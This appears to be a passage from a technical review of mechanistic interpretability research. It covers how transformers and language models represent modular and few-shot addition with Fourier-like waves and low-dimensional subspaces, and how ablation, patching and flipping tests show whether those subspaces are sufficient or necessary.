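Two dimensions are enough for a head to begin the addition itself. The answer appears at the "=" token, where each head splits nearly all its attention between $a$ and $b$. For the head with frequency 52, the weight on $a$ is roughly $\tfrac12 + 0.29(\cos A - \cos B)$, and $b$ gets the rest. If the OV matrix writes $\cos A$ and $\sin A$ along two directions, the averaged output along them is

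$$\tfrac12(\cos A + \cos B) + 0.29(\cos A - \cos B)^2$$

$$\tfrac12(\sin A + \sin B) + 0.29(\cos A - \cos B)(\sin A - \sin B)$$

When multiplied out, the first line contains $-0.29\cos(A+B)$ and the second contains $-0.29\sin(A+B)$. The attention weights supply the multiplication that the algorithm requires, and the result stays in the same plane because it is an average of two vectors in that plane. The output also contains terms that don't depend on the sum alone, so the MLP is still needed.

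The two heads that write all five frequencies have almost the same OV matrix and opposite attention patterns. When one attends more to $a$, the other attends more to $b$, and together they add the vectors for $a$ and $b$. This strengthens the signal but forms no products, so the MLP has to form them for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

A sweep over $W_O$ should find that two dimensions are nearly enough for each single-frequency head. Nanda and colleagues removed the heads only as a whole, and setting all their outputs to zero raised the loss to 24.3. The loss also rose to 19.1 when they deleted the "=" token's starting vector from the residual stream after attention, even though that vector is the same for every question and so contains no information about $a$ or $b$. The sweep should use mean ablation, because setting the removed dimensions to zero could raise the loss in a similar way.

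### A subspace that grows after the task is learned

Schiffman measured the size of the subspace throughout training in his three addition networks, which are two-layer transformers of width 128. He trained them on half of the 2,809 questions for p = 53, with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network). Every 100 epochs, he used ACE to rank directions in a layer's whole hidden state, so his results concern the residual stream rather than $W_O$.

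Test accuracy stayed near chance until about epoch 800, when all three networks began to generalise. The subspaces that ACE found were neither sufficient nor necessary before then, but were both from that point on. Schiffman describes the subspace as forming at this point, while Nanda and colleagues found that the algorithm develops well before accuracy rises. Both accounts can be right, because ACE ranks directions by their current effect on the scores, and memorised answers probably dominate those scores before generalisation.

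Schiffman also checked that the subspace holds rotations, without assuming a particular frequency. For each answer, he averaged the activations over all questions with that answer, then fitted a single matrix that takes the average for $c$ to the average for $c + 1$. If the averages lie on circles, this matrix is a set of rotations, and its eigenvalues have magnitude 1. At epoch 800 the magnitudes moved to 1. Each network had several frequencies, although one would be enough in the ideal case.

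He then continued training to epoch 20,000. With weight decay on, the subspace grew from about 15 to about 50 dimensions. The number of necessary dimensions rose, but the number sufficient did not. By the end, the networks used nearly all 26 possible frequencies.

Schiffman counts a subspace as sufficient if keeping only that subspace leaves accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the intact network's. He counts it as necessary if removing it lowers accuracy to 3.8%, twice chance. At epoch 2,000, the first ten ACE directions were sufficient, but he had to remove 18 to meet the standard for necessity. If each frequency takes two dimensions, five frequencies were sufficient, but removing the best eight still left accuracy above 3.8%.

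The order of the directions made a large difference. As a control, he shuffled the directions within the same 53-dimensional space. It then took 44 directions to preserve performance and 49 to destroy it. In reverse order, it took 51 and 53. The control is demanding because every direction in that space can affect the answer.

The figure of 50 is the largest of three numbers: the sufficient dimension, the necessary dimension, and the number of directions that hold 99% of ACE's combined measure of activity and relevance. With 53 output scores, ACE can rank at most 53 directions, and any beyond that are arbitrary. Some measurements exceeded this limit. Since 53 answers can differ from their average along at most 52 dimensions, a necessary subspace of about 50 dimensions includes nearly everything the output can use. After long training, a few dimensions are still enough to perform the task,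 but almost every dimension that affects the answer contains usable information about it.

To find the cause of the growth, Schiffman copied each network at epoch 900 and switched off weight decay in one of the copies. In that copy, the subspace stayed compact and the number of frequencies stayed stable. Dropout remained on in both copies, so it can't explain the growth by itself.

### Why smaller weights can mean more frequencies

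Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it can favour spreading a computation over more weights instead of simplifying the network. For example, two weights of 1 can have the same effect as one weight of 2, with half the penalty. Schiffman bases his explanation on this. Once the network answers everything correctly, training on the task hardly changes the weights, and weight decay pushes them towards the smallest sum of squares that keeps the right answer ahead by some margin $\delta$.

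Let $\alpha_w$ be the amplitude of frequency $w$. If the frequencies use separate weights, the sum of squared weights is roughly $\sum_w \alpha_w^2$. The problem is then to minimise this sum subject to

$$\sum_w \alpha_w \psi_w \ge \delta, \qquad \psi_w = 1 - \cos\frac{2\pi w}{p}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared weight is smallest when the amplitudes are proportional to $\psi_w$, so every frequency is active. This minimum is $\delta^2/\sum_w \psi_w^2$. For p = 53, the sum is 39.75, and the best single frequency, w = 26, contributes 3.99. Using that frequency alone would take about ten times as much squared weight.

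This version considers only wrong answers that are off by 1. The real requirement covers every wrong answer and is stricter, because w = 26 leaves a gap of just 0.007 to answers that are off by 2. It also strengthens the case for spreading weight across frequencies. The average gap over the 52 wrong answers is 53/52 times the sum of the amplitudes, and the smallest gap can't exceed that average. For a given sum of squares, equal amplitudes give the largest sum and make all the gaps equal. The smallest weights that achieve a given smallest gap therefore use all 26 frequencies equally. Using only frequencies 4, 13 and 16, at equal amplitudes, would take nearly 150 times as much squared weight for the same smallest gap.

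He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, reached a similar conclusion for a fully connected network with one hidden layer and no attention. With the number of neurons fixed, spreading them over all frequencies gave the largest gap between right and wrong answers. Their trained network for p = 23 used all 11 available frequencies.

But weight decay doesn't always have this effect. Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay for up to 40,000 epochs, and the networks ended with only a few frequencies. Their p = 53 networks kept three or four out of 26, even though weight decay was five times as strong as in the p = 113 network. One possible reason is that an amplitude comes from multiplying several weight matrices, so the weight decay penalty doesn't have to grow with the square of the amplitude, as the argument assumes it does.

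Dropout may also contribute, since it favors networks that keep spare copies. When Nanda and colleagues used dropout instead of weight decay, their successful networks had five to nine frequencies. When Schiffman switched off weight decay in one run, dropout alone did not make the subspace grow, but this does not show whether weight decay alone would have.

### Removing frequencies in networks without attention

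Other architectures learn similar algorithms, and their accuracy curves help distinguish the effects of the task from those of a particular network. These architectures have no attention heads, so their results do not concern $W_O$.

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on addition modulo p. The network reads the input one token at a time and updates a single hidden state of 256 numbers. For p = 113, the trained network used six frequencies. Rangamani truncated the SVD of each weight matrix to find the lowest rank that still gave 100% accuracy. The unembedding matrix needed 12 directions, as expected for two per frequency, and these formed six pairs, each with one dominant frequency.

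Removing any one frequency from the unembedding matrix left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing them one after another gave the following:

| Frequencies left | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

The noisy version of the algorithm predicts this pattern. A single exact frequency would give 100% accuracy, but for p = 113 the correct answer would score only 0.0015 higher than the next best, so small errors in the scores are enough to change most answers. No single frequency is necessary here, but the six are necessary as a group.

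The rule of two dimensions per frequency did not hold for every matrix. The matrix that updates the hidden state needed 32 directions, even though the network had only six frequencies. In the embedding matrix, 12 directions were enough, but the strongest one mixed frequencies 47 and 29, which can happen when singular values are close. Removing singular directions one by one may therefore damage two frequencies at once, and the resulting curve would not match the curve from removing frequencies one by one.

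Schiffman and Rangamani both removed the most important directions or a chosen list of frequencies. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) added a direct comparison with random frequencies. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons for addition modulo p = 31, which has 15 frequencies. They filtered the weights applied to the two input numbers, so each frequency covers two dimensions for each number. They ranked the frequencies by their strength in these weights, without using the network's answers.

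They also compared standard networks, trained with an ordinary method, with equalised networks. In the equalised networks, they rescaled the learning signal so that every neuron in the first layer received the same amount, which spread the computation more evenly over the neurons. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five networks of each kind.

| Number of frequencies | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
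|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, keep strongest | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard, keep random | 10% | 21% | 40% | 58% | 76% | 90% |
| Standard, remove strongest | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Standard, remove random | 94% | 83% | 62% | 44% | 27% | 13% |
| Equalised, keep strongest | 14% | 42% | 69% | 86% | 93% | 96% |
| Equalised, keep random | 10% | 23% | 43% | 64% | 80% | 92% |
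| Equalised, remove strongest | 91% | 73% | 46% | 23% | 10% | 3% |
| Equalised, remove random | 94% | 87% | 71% | 50% | 32% | 16% |

The random rows matter because removing six random frequencies lowers the standard network's accuracy to 62%, so a fall to that level would be weak evidence that a chosen set of six is special. Accuracy depends more on the six strongest frequencies. Removing them lowers it to 19%, and keeping only those six preserves 86%, compared with 40% for a random six.

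The standard network needs about ten frequencies to keep full accuracy, and removing the strongest ten reduces its accuracy to chance. It is therefore much less redundant than the transformers that Schiffman trained for 20,000 epochs, where the number that had to be removed to destroy accuracy rose far above the number that was enough to preserve it.

The equalised network depends less on any small group of frequencies. Removing its four strongest frequencies leaves 73% accuracy, compared with 44% in the standard network. Sager and colleagues found that both networks use the same kind of algorithm, and before any frequencies are removed, the networks' accuracies differ by only about two percentage points. The number of dimensions a sweep finds therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the task.

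The cosine formula is also incomplete, explaining only 57% of the variance in the standard network's scores and 42% in the equalised network's. Yet the fitted formula alone gives the correct answer to every test question. Much of what the networks compute beyond it seems unnecessary for the right answer, but it could still affect which mistakes they make after losing some frequencies.

He and colleagues derived one way in which the mistakes can differ. In their idealised network, each neuron squares its input, and this multiplies each frequency's score by $\cos^2(\pi w(a-b)/p)$. Multiplying out gives

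$$\tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi w(a+b-c)}{p} + \tfrac14\cos\frac{2\pi w(2a-c)}{p} + \tfrac14\cos\frac{2\pi w(2b-c)}{p}$$

Summed over all frequencies, the score has its main peak at the right answer and false peaks half as high at $2a$ and $2b$. For 3 + 8 with p = 23, the right answer is 11 and the false peaks are at 6 and 16. The score gap between the right answer and these two is half the gap between it and the other candidates, so they are the most likely mistakes. Their distance from the right answer varies with the two inputs.

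Sager and colleagues looked for a closely related factor in their own networks and found almost no trace of it. Similar networks can therefore be prone to different mistakes. To predict these mistakes, a researcher first has to check whether the scores depend on $a - b$ as well as on $a + b$.

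## Removing dimensions in language models that add numbers

A language model learns to add from ordinary text, so researchers do not know its method in advance and have to find the components involved before they can remove any dimensions. Hu and colleagues have done this most completely for attention outputs. They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct five examples of adding a hidden constant k (from 1 to 30), then a new number to add k to. The model answered correctly 87% of the time.

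### From 1,024 heads to three

The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each. For each constant, the researchers averaged every head's output at the last token over many prompts. They added a weighted sum of these averages to a prompt that contained only the new number. They trained the weights, one per head, to make the model answer correctly while keeping most of them near zero. This left 33 heads. With only their averages, the model reached 85% accuracy, almost as high as with real examples.

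Training all the weights together worked much better than scoring each head separately, as an earlier method by Todd and colleagues does. That method's top 33 heads reached only 31%, although 13 of them also appear in the new set.

The researchers then narrowed the search by layer. In each test, they kept some of the 33 heads at their average for the right constant and mean-ablated the others.

| Heads that kept their constant-specific average | Accuracy |
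|---|---|
| All 33 | 85% |
| Those in layers 13 and 15 | 83% |
| Those in layer 15 | 71% |
| Those in layer 13 | 27% |
| Those in layer 14 | 3% |
| All except those in layers 13 and 15 | 5% |

Within layers 13 and 15, three heads were enough for 79%. They are heads 15.1, 15.2 and 13.6.

### From 128 dimensions to six

In each head, six principal components account for 97% of the variance between the averages for the 30 constants. When Hu and colleagues kept only those six of each head's 128 dimensions, in all three heads at once, accuracy fell from 79% to 76%.

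The figure of six is per head, so the three heads together may use up to 18 dimensions of the residual stream. That is still fewer than the 68 to 73 dimensions of the whole stream that Tang and colleagues used in Llama 3 8B to restore 78.8% of the accuracy lost when they corrupted a prompt's examples of factual relations.

The addition experiment gives accuracy only at six dimensions and at 128, so four or five dimensions might do nearly as well.

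The six principal components are hard to interpret individually. Along most of them, the coordinates of the 30 constants rise and fall somewhat regularly as k grows. The researchers searched for linear combinations of the six coordinates that reproduce pure waves, and found six such waves, with periods 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. Each wave has its own direction in the head's subspace, given by its linear combination.

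Close fits to six different waves are unlikely to be an accident, because a random six of the 29 dimensions available to the averages would capture only about 21% of the variance of any given wave. But the evidence for real repetition is much stronger for the short periods. The constants 1 to 30 cover three full cycles of a wave with period 10, but only 1.2 cycles with period 25 and 0.6 of a cycle with period 50. Over that range, a smooth curve that never repeats could fit as well as the two slowest waves do.

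### Which digit goes wrong

Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 all repeat when k grows by 10, so they can encode only the units digit of k. Hu and colleagues call the four directions with these periods the unit subspace. The other two directions, with periods 25 and 50, form the magnitude subspace. They change slowly as k grows and indicate roughly how large it is.

For example, if k = 17 and the query is 25, the right answer is 42. This example assumes that every wave is a cosine of height 1, except for one of the two with period 10, which is a sine. The distances below show how far the coordinates for other constants lie from those for 17. They are only illustrative, because the fitted waves have their own heights and phases.

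| Constant | Answer it would give | Distance in the unit subspace | Distance in the magnitude subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 41 | 2.37 | 0.24 |
| 18 | 43 | 2.09 | 0.26 |
| 27 | 52 | 0 | 1.37 |

If only the unit subspace remains, later layers can't distinguish 17 from 7 or 27, so the likely errors are 32 and 52, which have the right units digit but the wrong tens digit. If only the magnitude subspace remains, later layers can easily distinguish 17 from 7 and 27, but less easily from 16 and 18, so the likely errors are 41 and 43.

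The experiments on head 15.2 match this prediction. Keeping only the unit subspace left few errors in the units digit, even for constants where the full answer was usually wrong. Removing the unit subspace caused many errors in the units digit, and these accounted for almost all the wrong answers. The researchers report similar results for the magnitude subspace and the tens digit. The evidence is slightly weaker for head 13.6, which also supports less of the task on its own. The researchers plot error rates for each constant but give no averages, so the size of the effects is less clear than the overall pattern.

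The separation between digits can't be perfect, because addition involves carrying. With a query of 25, an error that changes the constant from 15 to 14 changes the answer from 40 to 39. Both digits of the answer are then wrong, although only the units digit of the constant was.

By contrast, removing the period-2 direction, which should encode whether k is odd or even, barely raised the error rates. A likely reason is redundancy. The two waves with period 10 place the ten possible units digits around a circle, and a digit's place on the circle already determines its parity. The period-2 wave only moves neighbouring digits further apart. In the example, removing it cuts the distance between 17 and 18 from 2.09 to 0.62, which may still be enough to tell them apart. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that parity is easy to get right because a random guess is correct half the time. That doesn't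 explain the result, because a model that guessed parity would get at least half its answers wrong.

### Tracing the constant back to the examples

A head's projected output splits into one contribution per token, so the researchers could trace which tokens the constant comes from. For all three heads, the contributions peak at the tokens that hold the examples' answers, such as the 9 in "4 → 9". Both factors in each contribution, the attention weight and the amount that the OV matrix writes into the six-dimensional subspace, peak at these tokens.

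Hu and colleagues compared each token's projected vector with the head's average for every constant from 1 to 30 to see what the token contributes. The best match was consistently the difference between that example's answer and its input. This held even when examples in the same prompt used conflicting constants. For instance, the head extracts 5 from "4 → 9" and 8 from "20 → 28".

The token 9 doesn't determine the constant by itself, since it could equally follow 2 or 6. Earlier attention layers must therefore have added information about the preceding 4 to the 9's vector by layer 13. This means the three heads collect differences that the model has already largely computed.

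The signals from the five examples also vary from prompt to prompt. To see whether these variations are related, the researchers measured the signal at each example's answer in 100 prompts per constant and calculated the correlation for all ten pairs of positions. They then summed the negative and positive correlations separately. The last column of the table is calculated from their sums. If five signals have the same variance and their pairwise correlations add up to $S$, the variance of their total is $5 + 2S$ times that of a single signal, or 5 times if they are independent.

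| Head | Negative correlations | Positive correlations | Variance of the total, relative to independent signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.2 | −2.01 | 0.27 | 30% |
| 15.1 | −1.95 | 0.05 | 24% |
| 13.6 | −0.76 | 0.28 | 81% |

When one example gives an unusually strong signal in the layer 15 heads, the others tend to give weaker ones, so the total varies less than it would if the signals were independent. The sum of correlations can't fall below −2.5, where the variance of the total would be zero, and head 15.1 comes fairly close. Hu and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as self-correction, in which later examples suppress errors from earlier ones. The correlations are consistent with this but don't establish it. One could test it directly by changing the signal from the first example and checking whether the later signals move in the opposite direction.

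Work on other tasks supports the idea that examples contribute separately, but its support for self-correction is less clear. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as naming a country's capital, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They summed the outputs of the heads that convey the task, then approximated the resulting vector by a weighted sum of the vectors each example produces alone. The average cosine similarity between the approximation and the original vector was at least 0.925. Examples did influence one another, but the most consistent benefit came from shifting attention towards the informative ones. Changes in the value vectors helped on some tasks more than others. The self-correction in the addition task would be a change in the value vectors, because the correlations leave out the attention weights.

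### What the three heads leave out

With the three heads mean-ablated, the model still correctly answers 43% of ordinary five-example prompts, so the constant must also reach the last token by other routes.

The remaining 30 selected heads don't seem to explain this, since keeping every selected head outside layers 13 and 15 gave only 5% accuracy. The missing route may involve heads outside the 33, or later components that compensate when the main heads fail. It may also depend on the particular query number. The transplant test can't detect this because averaging a head's output over many prompts removes anything specific to one query.

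### Smaller Llama models and Qwen

The same procedure identified three heads in a single layer of each of three other models. These are heads 14.1, 14.2 and 14.12 in both versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and heads 21.0, 21.2 and 21.5 in Qwen2.5 7B.

| Model | Five real examples | All selected heads | Three heads | Best single head, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 50% | 62% | 60% | 78% |
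| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 75% | 70% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 34% | 29% | 29% |

In the smaller Llama models, transplanted averages work better than real examples. The last column gives results after the researchers multiplied the head's average by four or five, which raised accuracy to 95% in Llama 3.2 3B. An average over many prompts has less noise than the signal in any one of them, and amplification makes it stand out further. High accuracy in this test therefore shows that a head's output contains the constant in a form later layers can use, but not that the head supplies enough of it in a normal run.

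The smaller Llama models also have the same six dimensions and periods. Qwen differs in almost every respect. Its selected set has 210 heads but reaches only 34%, so the experiment didn't localise most of the ability. Eight components, not six, account for most of the variance between constants. Head 21.0 shows the same waves, but the other two heads behave abruptly differently across the ranges 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30. The constant they read from an example is sometimes off by 10 or 20. Self-correction is also inconsistent. In head 21.2, the positive correlations add up to 2.62 and the negative ones to only −0.37, so variations in the signals reinforce each other.

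Hu and colleagues suspect that tokenisation causes the difference. Llama models treat every number below 100 as one token, while Qwen splits numbers into digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives this some support, as it found that the tokeniser determines whether wave-like number representations emerge in models trained on addition from scratch. But single-token numbers don't guarantee the pattern seen in Llama, because the paper also found that addition with such numbers allows several strategies and that the choice of optimiser affects which representation a model learns.

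Gemma 4 12B, a second model that writes numbers digit by digit, also relies less on waves. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, used DAS on its residual stream near the end of the network. They chose a subspace of 22 dimensions, the smallest size they tried that kept at least 90% of the effect of 32 dimensions. Swapping this subspace between two prompts made the model write the other prompt's answer in 69–86% of cases. The 11 directions within it that best matched waves recovered only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

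Part of the subspace in Gemma holds a digit that the model hasn't yet written. Only nine of the 22 dimensions directly affect the choice among the ten digits. Juan and colleagues swapped just the other 13 between pairs of numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The model still wrote the same first digit, but in 77.6% of cases it then wrote the second digit of the other number. A test that scores only the next token would have missed this effect and might have counted the 13 dimensions as irrelevant.

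### The number helix

The waves also appear when the prompt gives both numbers, so the model doesn't have to infer either one. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums such as 17 + 25 in GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, and ran further tests on Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They projected the residual stream instead of attention head outputs.

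They proposed that the vector at a number's token has the form

$$h_a = C\Big(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\Big)^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

with one cosine and one sine for each period. The matrix $C$ holds the direction for each function. With a single period, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, circling as they move along a line. Four periods give four circles that share one line, for nine functions in total. For whole numbers, the sine with period 2 is always zero, so the helix occupies at most eight dimensions of GPT-J's 4,096.

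To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a different sum, such as 60 + 25, and replaced the vector at the first number's token with the one for 17. They measured how much this raised the model's score for 42, the answer to 17 + 25. They then repeated the test with approximations of the vector for 17. The table gives the rise for each at its best layer.

| Vector used as the replacement | Rise in the right answer's score |
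|---|---|
| The actual vector | 8.34 |
| Helix, nine functions | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix preserved 86% of the full effect, compared with 73% for PCA, although PCA reproduced the recorded vectors more closely. The helix also worked on numbers left out of the fit, but failed when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers.

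The advantage is specific to addition and a few similar tasks. PCA did better for dividing by 5 and rounding down, for multiplying by 1.5, and for solving x − a = 0. The vector for a number therefore contains information beyond the helix that matters in other calculations.

Removing the helix directions from the residual stream at the first number's token damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. By this test, the helix is close to necessary for addition as well as sufficient.

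At the last token, a helix for the sum a + b fits the residual stream well, and at some layers it preserves more of the answer than 27 principal components do. Attention does little of the adding in GPT-J. Patching 20 of its 448 heads gives 84% of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of those 20 only copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark believe these MLPs use the trigonometric identities found in small networks, but couldn't isolate that step.

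GPT-J's own mistakes resemble those Llama makes when its magnitude subspace is removed. GPT-J answers 80.5% of the sums correctly. Its wrong answers are 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%, so the units digit is usually right. The scores of the possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the closest competitors of 42 are 32 and 52. Forgetting to carry is a less likely explanation, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to more than 10.

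A model may store the units digit separately from the size because position along a line is too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers by their positions along it. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.997, but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80%. Small errors in position are enough to confuse 42 with 41 or 43. A circle with period 10 spreads neighbouring numbers much further apart, so the line is needed only to distinguish 42 from 32 and 52.

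*Arithmetic in the Wild* found the same components in Llama 3.1 8B, as waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The model also uses them for questions about months. To find the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from such a question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model often answered 14, and sometimes 114. They suggest that the copied subspace need not specify the hundreds digit because sums of months are always small.

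This replication has limits too. The addition subspaces had up to 16 dimensions, the largest size tested, so 16 isn't an estimate of the minimum. The researchers also had to make the waves ten times as large as normal to change the model's answer using the waves alone. They acknowledge that the waves may not be enough to override the rest of the computation.

### One algorithm or many heuristics

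Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models combine many simple rules, each carried out by individual MLP neurons, rather than adding with a single coherent algorithm. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when an input is even or when the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Each rule raises the scores of many answers, and the correct answer scores highest because more rules raise its score.

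Their evidence comes from removing neurons. Keeping about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer of the second half of the model was enough to preserve most of its arithmetic ability. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the questions it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other questions fell less. Switching off neurons from several rules that apply to the same question reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from other rules.

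Much of this fits the wave account. A rule about even numbers is a wave with period 2, a rule about the last digit combines waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, and a rule about a range depends on magnitude. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons, and using the fits in place of the real activity preserved about 75% of the performance. *Arithmetic in the Wild* examines 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, which fall into separate groups by period. Each neuron writes to the waves that match its activity.

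Researchers disagree about whether the waves are the whole mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues consider them only a part of it, and the evidence from Llama favours that view. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum explains less in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J. They think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, possibly because its MLPs are designed differently. But the boundaries between rules depend on choices that Nikankin and colleagues made. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the questions that activated it most overlapped with the expected ones by more than 60%, and they compiled the list of rules by inspecting activity patterns by eye. A neuron that follows a smooth wave could therefore be classified as following a rule about a range.

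The objection does little to weaken the finding about Llama's three heads. Nikankin and colleagues also found that only a few heads matter for arithmetic and that these copy information to the last token, where MLPs produce the answer. Six dimensions per head can carry the constant there whether the MLPs then rotate it around circles or apply a hundred separate rules to it. Removing part of the MLPs should have different effects under the two accounts. Losing one rule should mainly hurt the questions it applies to, while losing one wave should make the same feature of the sum, such as its units digit, less accurate on every question.

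## Testing that the subspace is needed and ruling out false positives

In the Llama 3 addition task, three heads are nearly enough to supply the hidden constant, yet the model still answers 43% of prompts correctly without them. Results like this are common because networks often hold the same information in more than one place. Keeping only a subspace tests whether later layers can work with it alone, while removing it tests whether they can work without it, which they may be able to do if another copy of the information remains.

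Suppose an activation has two coordinates that both equal $s$, where $s$ is +1 if the answer is even and −1 if it is odd. Later layers add the coordinates and use the sign of the sum. Keeping only the first coordinate leaves a sum of $s$, and so does removing it. The same is true of the second, so each coordinate is sufficient but not necessary. The two copies vary together along (1, 1), so keeping only that direction preserves both and removing it deletes both, which makes the direction sufficient and necessary.

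The same method works for any yes-or-no variable. Removing the direction along which the average activations for "yes" and "no" differ makes the two averages equal, so no linear readout of what remains correlates with the answer. A model that still answers correctly must be using a nonlinear feature of that activation or getting the answer from somewhere else, such as another token. Variables with many values are harder to remove. In modular addition, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so each frequency needs its own plane. This is how the number of necessary dimensions could keep growing under weight decay.

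A third intervention reverses the part of the activation in the subspace, measured from the average $\mu$:

$$h - 2P(h - \mu)$$

Suppose the first copy is twice as large, so the activation is $(2s, s)$. Removing the first coordinate leaves a sum of $s$, which still has the right sign. Flipping the sign of that coordinate instead gives $-2s + s = -s$, which has the wrong sign. A subspace can therefore control the answer even if the model still answers correctly when the subspace is removed.

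Removing the subspace can also push performance below chance. When Schiffman removed the single verb-agreement direction from six language models, the AUC fell to 0.10–0.24, where 0.5 is chance. His prompts paired the subject with a noun of the opposite number, as in "The key to the cabinets". Without the subject's number, the models probably matched the verb to the other noun.

### One site and two sites in the name task

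Schiffman used the name task with John and Mary to study a multi-step computation. He ran the same six models on pairs of prompts that differ only in which name appears twice, and projected their residual streams.

The first experiment tested only the last token, at the layer where flipping had the largest effect. A subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions was enough to control the answer there. Keeping only that subspace gave an AUC of 1.00, and flipping it reversed the answer almost every time (AUC of at most 0.02). But removing it left the AUC at 0.80 in GPT-2 Medium and at 0.95 or higher in the other five models.

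This also makes the result for keeping the subspace less impressive. Removing a subspace keeps all the other dimensions, so in five models those were nearly sufficient too. This is probably because neither intervention changes the earlier tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen site comes after layer 23 of 32, so attention in the nine later layers can read the repeated name's token again.

Schiffman then used two sites, the repeated name's token at an earlier layer and the last token at a later one. The table gives the total number of dimensions across both sites. He counted a subspace as sufficient if keeping it preserved the answer and flipping it reversed the answer. He counted removal as breaking the task only if removing the subspace at both sites lowered the AUC to 0.55. The last column shows results for the same subspaces on 27 new sentence frames with 40 new names.

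| Model | Dimensions sufficient | Dimensions removed to break the task | AUC after removal, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 16 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 49 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 23 | 62 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 67 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 | 143 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51 | 108 | 0.68 |

In every model, breaking the task requires removing at least twice as many dimensions as are needed to perform it. Usually, the subspaces at both the repeated name and the last token have to be removed. In five models, removing only the subspace at the repeated name left an AUC of 0.76–0.88, and removing only the one at the last token left 0.72–0.97. In GPT-2 Small, however, removing 14 dimensions at the repeated name was enough to lower the AUC to 0.52.

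Keeping and flipping carry over well to the new prompts, with an AUC above 0.99 when the subspaces are kept and below 0.07 when either site is flipped. Removal carries over less well, particularly in the three larger models. On another set of prompts with different templates, Schiffman needed 96 dimensions in Llama, 128 in Qwen and 256 in Gemma to lower the AUC to 0.55 or below. The figures of 67, 108 and 143 dimensions are therefore too low for the task in general.

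### A linear map between the sites

The two sites could hold independent copies of the answer or successive steps of one computation. To find out, Schiffman fitted a matrix $A$ to the differences between paired prompts:

$$\Delta z_{\text{last}} \approx A\,\Delta z_{\text{name}}$$

Here $z_{\text{name}}$ and $z_{\text{last}}$ are the coordinates in the two subspaces. He fitted the matrix $A$ on ordinary runs of the model, then swapped the contents of the subspace at the repeated name between paired prompts. $A$ predicted 61–87% of the resulting change at the last token, whereas a matrix fitted to shuffled pairs predicted about 0%. This is good evidence that the subspaces are successive steps rather than independent copies, because altering one independent copy would not change the other. The model's performance after a single removal suggests that information can also bypass each site.

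The map transfers between models. Schiffman used ordinary activations to align the coordinates of one model with those of another, then applied the first model's matrix to the second. On average, the transferred matrix predicted 60% of the change at the last token, compared with 77% for the second model's own matrix.

The same experiment shows why predicting an answer from a direction is weaker evidence than changing the answer with it. At the repeated name, a single direction predicted the right name almost perfectly, but changing the activation along that direction did not reliably reverse the model's answer, with AUC ranging from 0.45 to 1 across the six models. Schiffman also had to add the difference between the two names' own vectors, which brought the AUC below 0.03 in every model.

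### How a patch can create a signal

Changing an activation along one direction can alter a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, so successful control can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this and called it an interpretability illusion.

The illusion combines two directions. The first is active but disconnected, meaning that the activation along it differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second is connected but dormant, meaning that a change along it would affect later layers, but the activation along it is the same on every prompt. Neither direction can affect the answer in a normal run.

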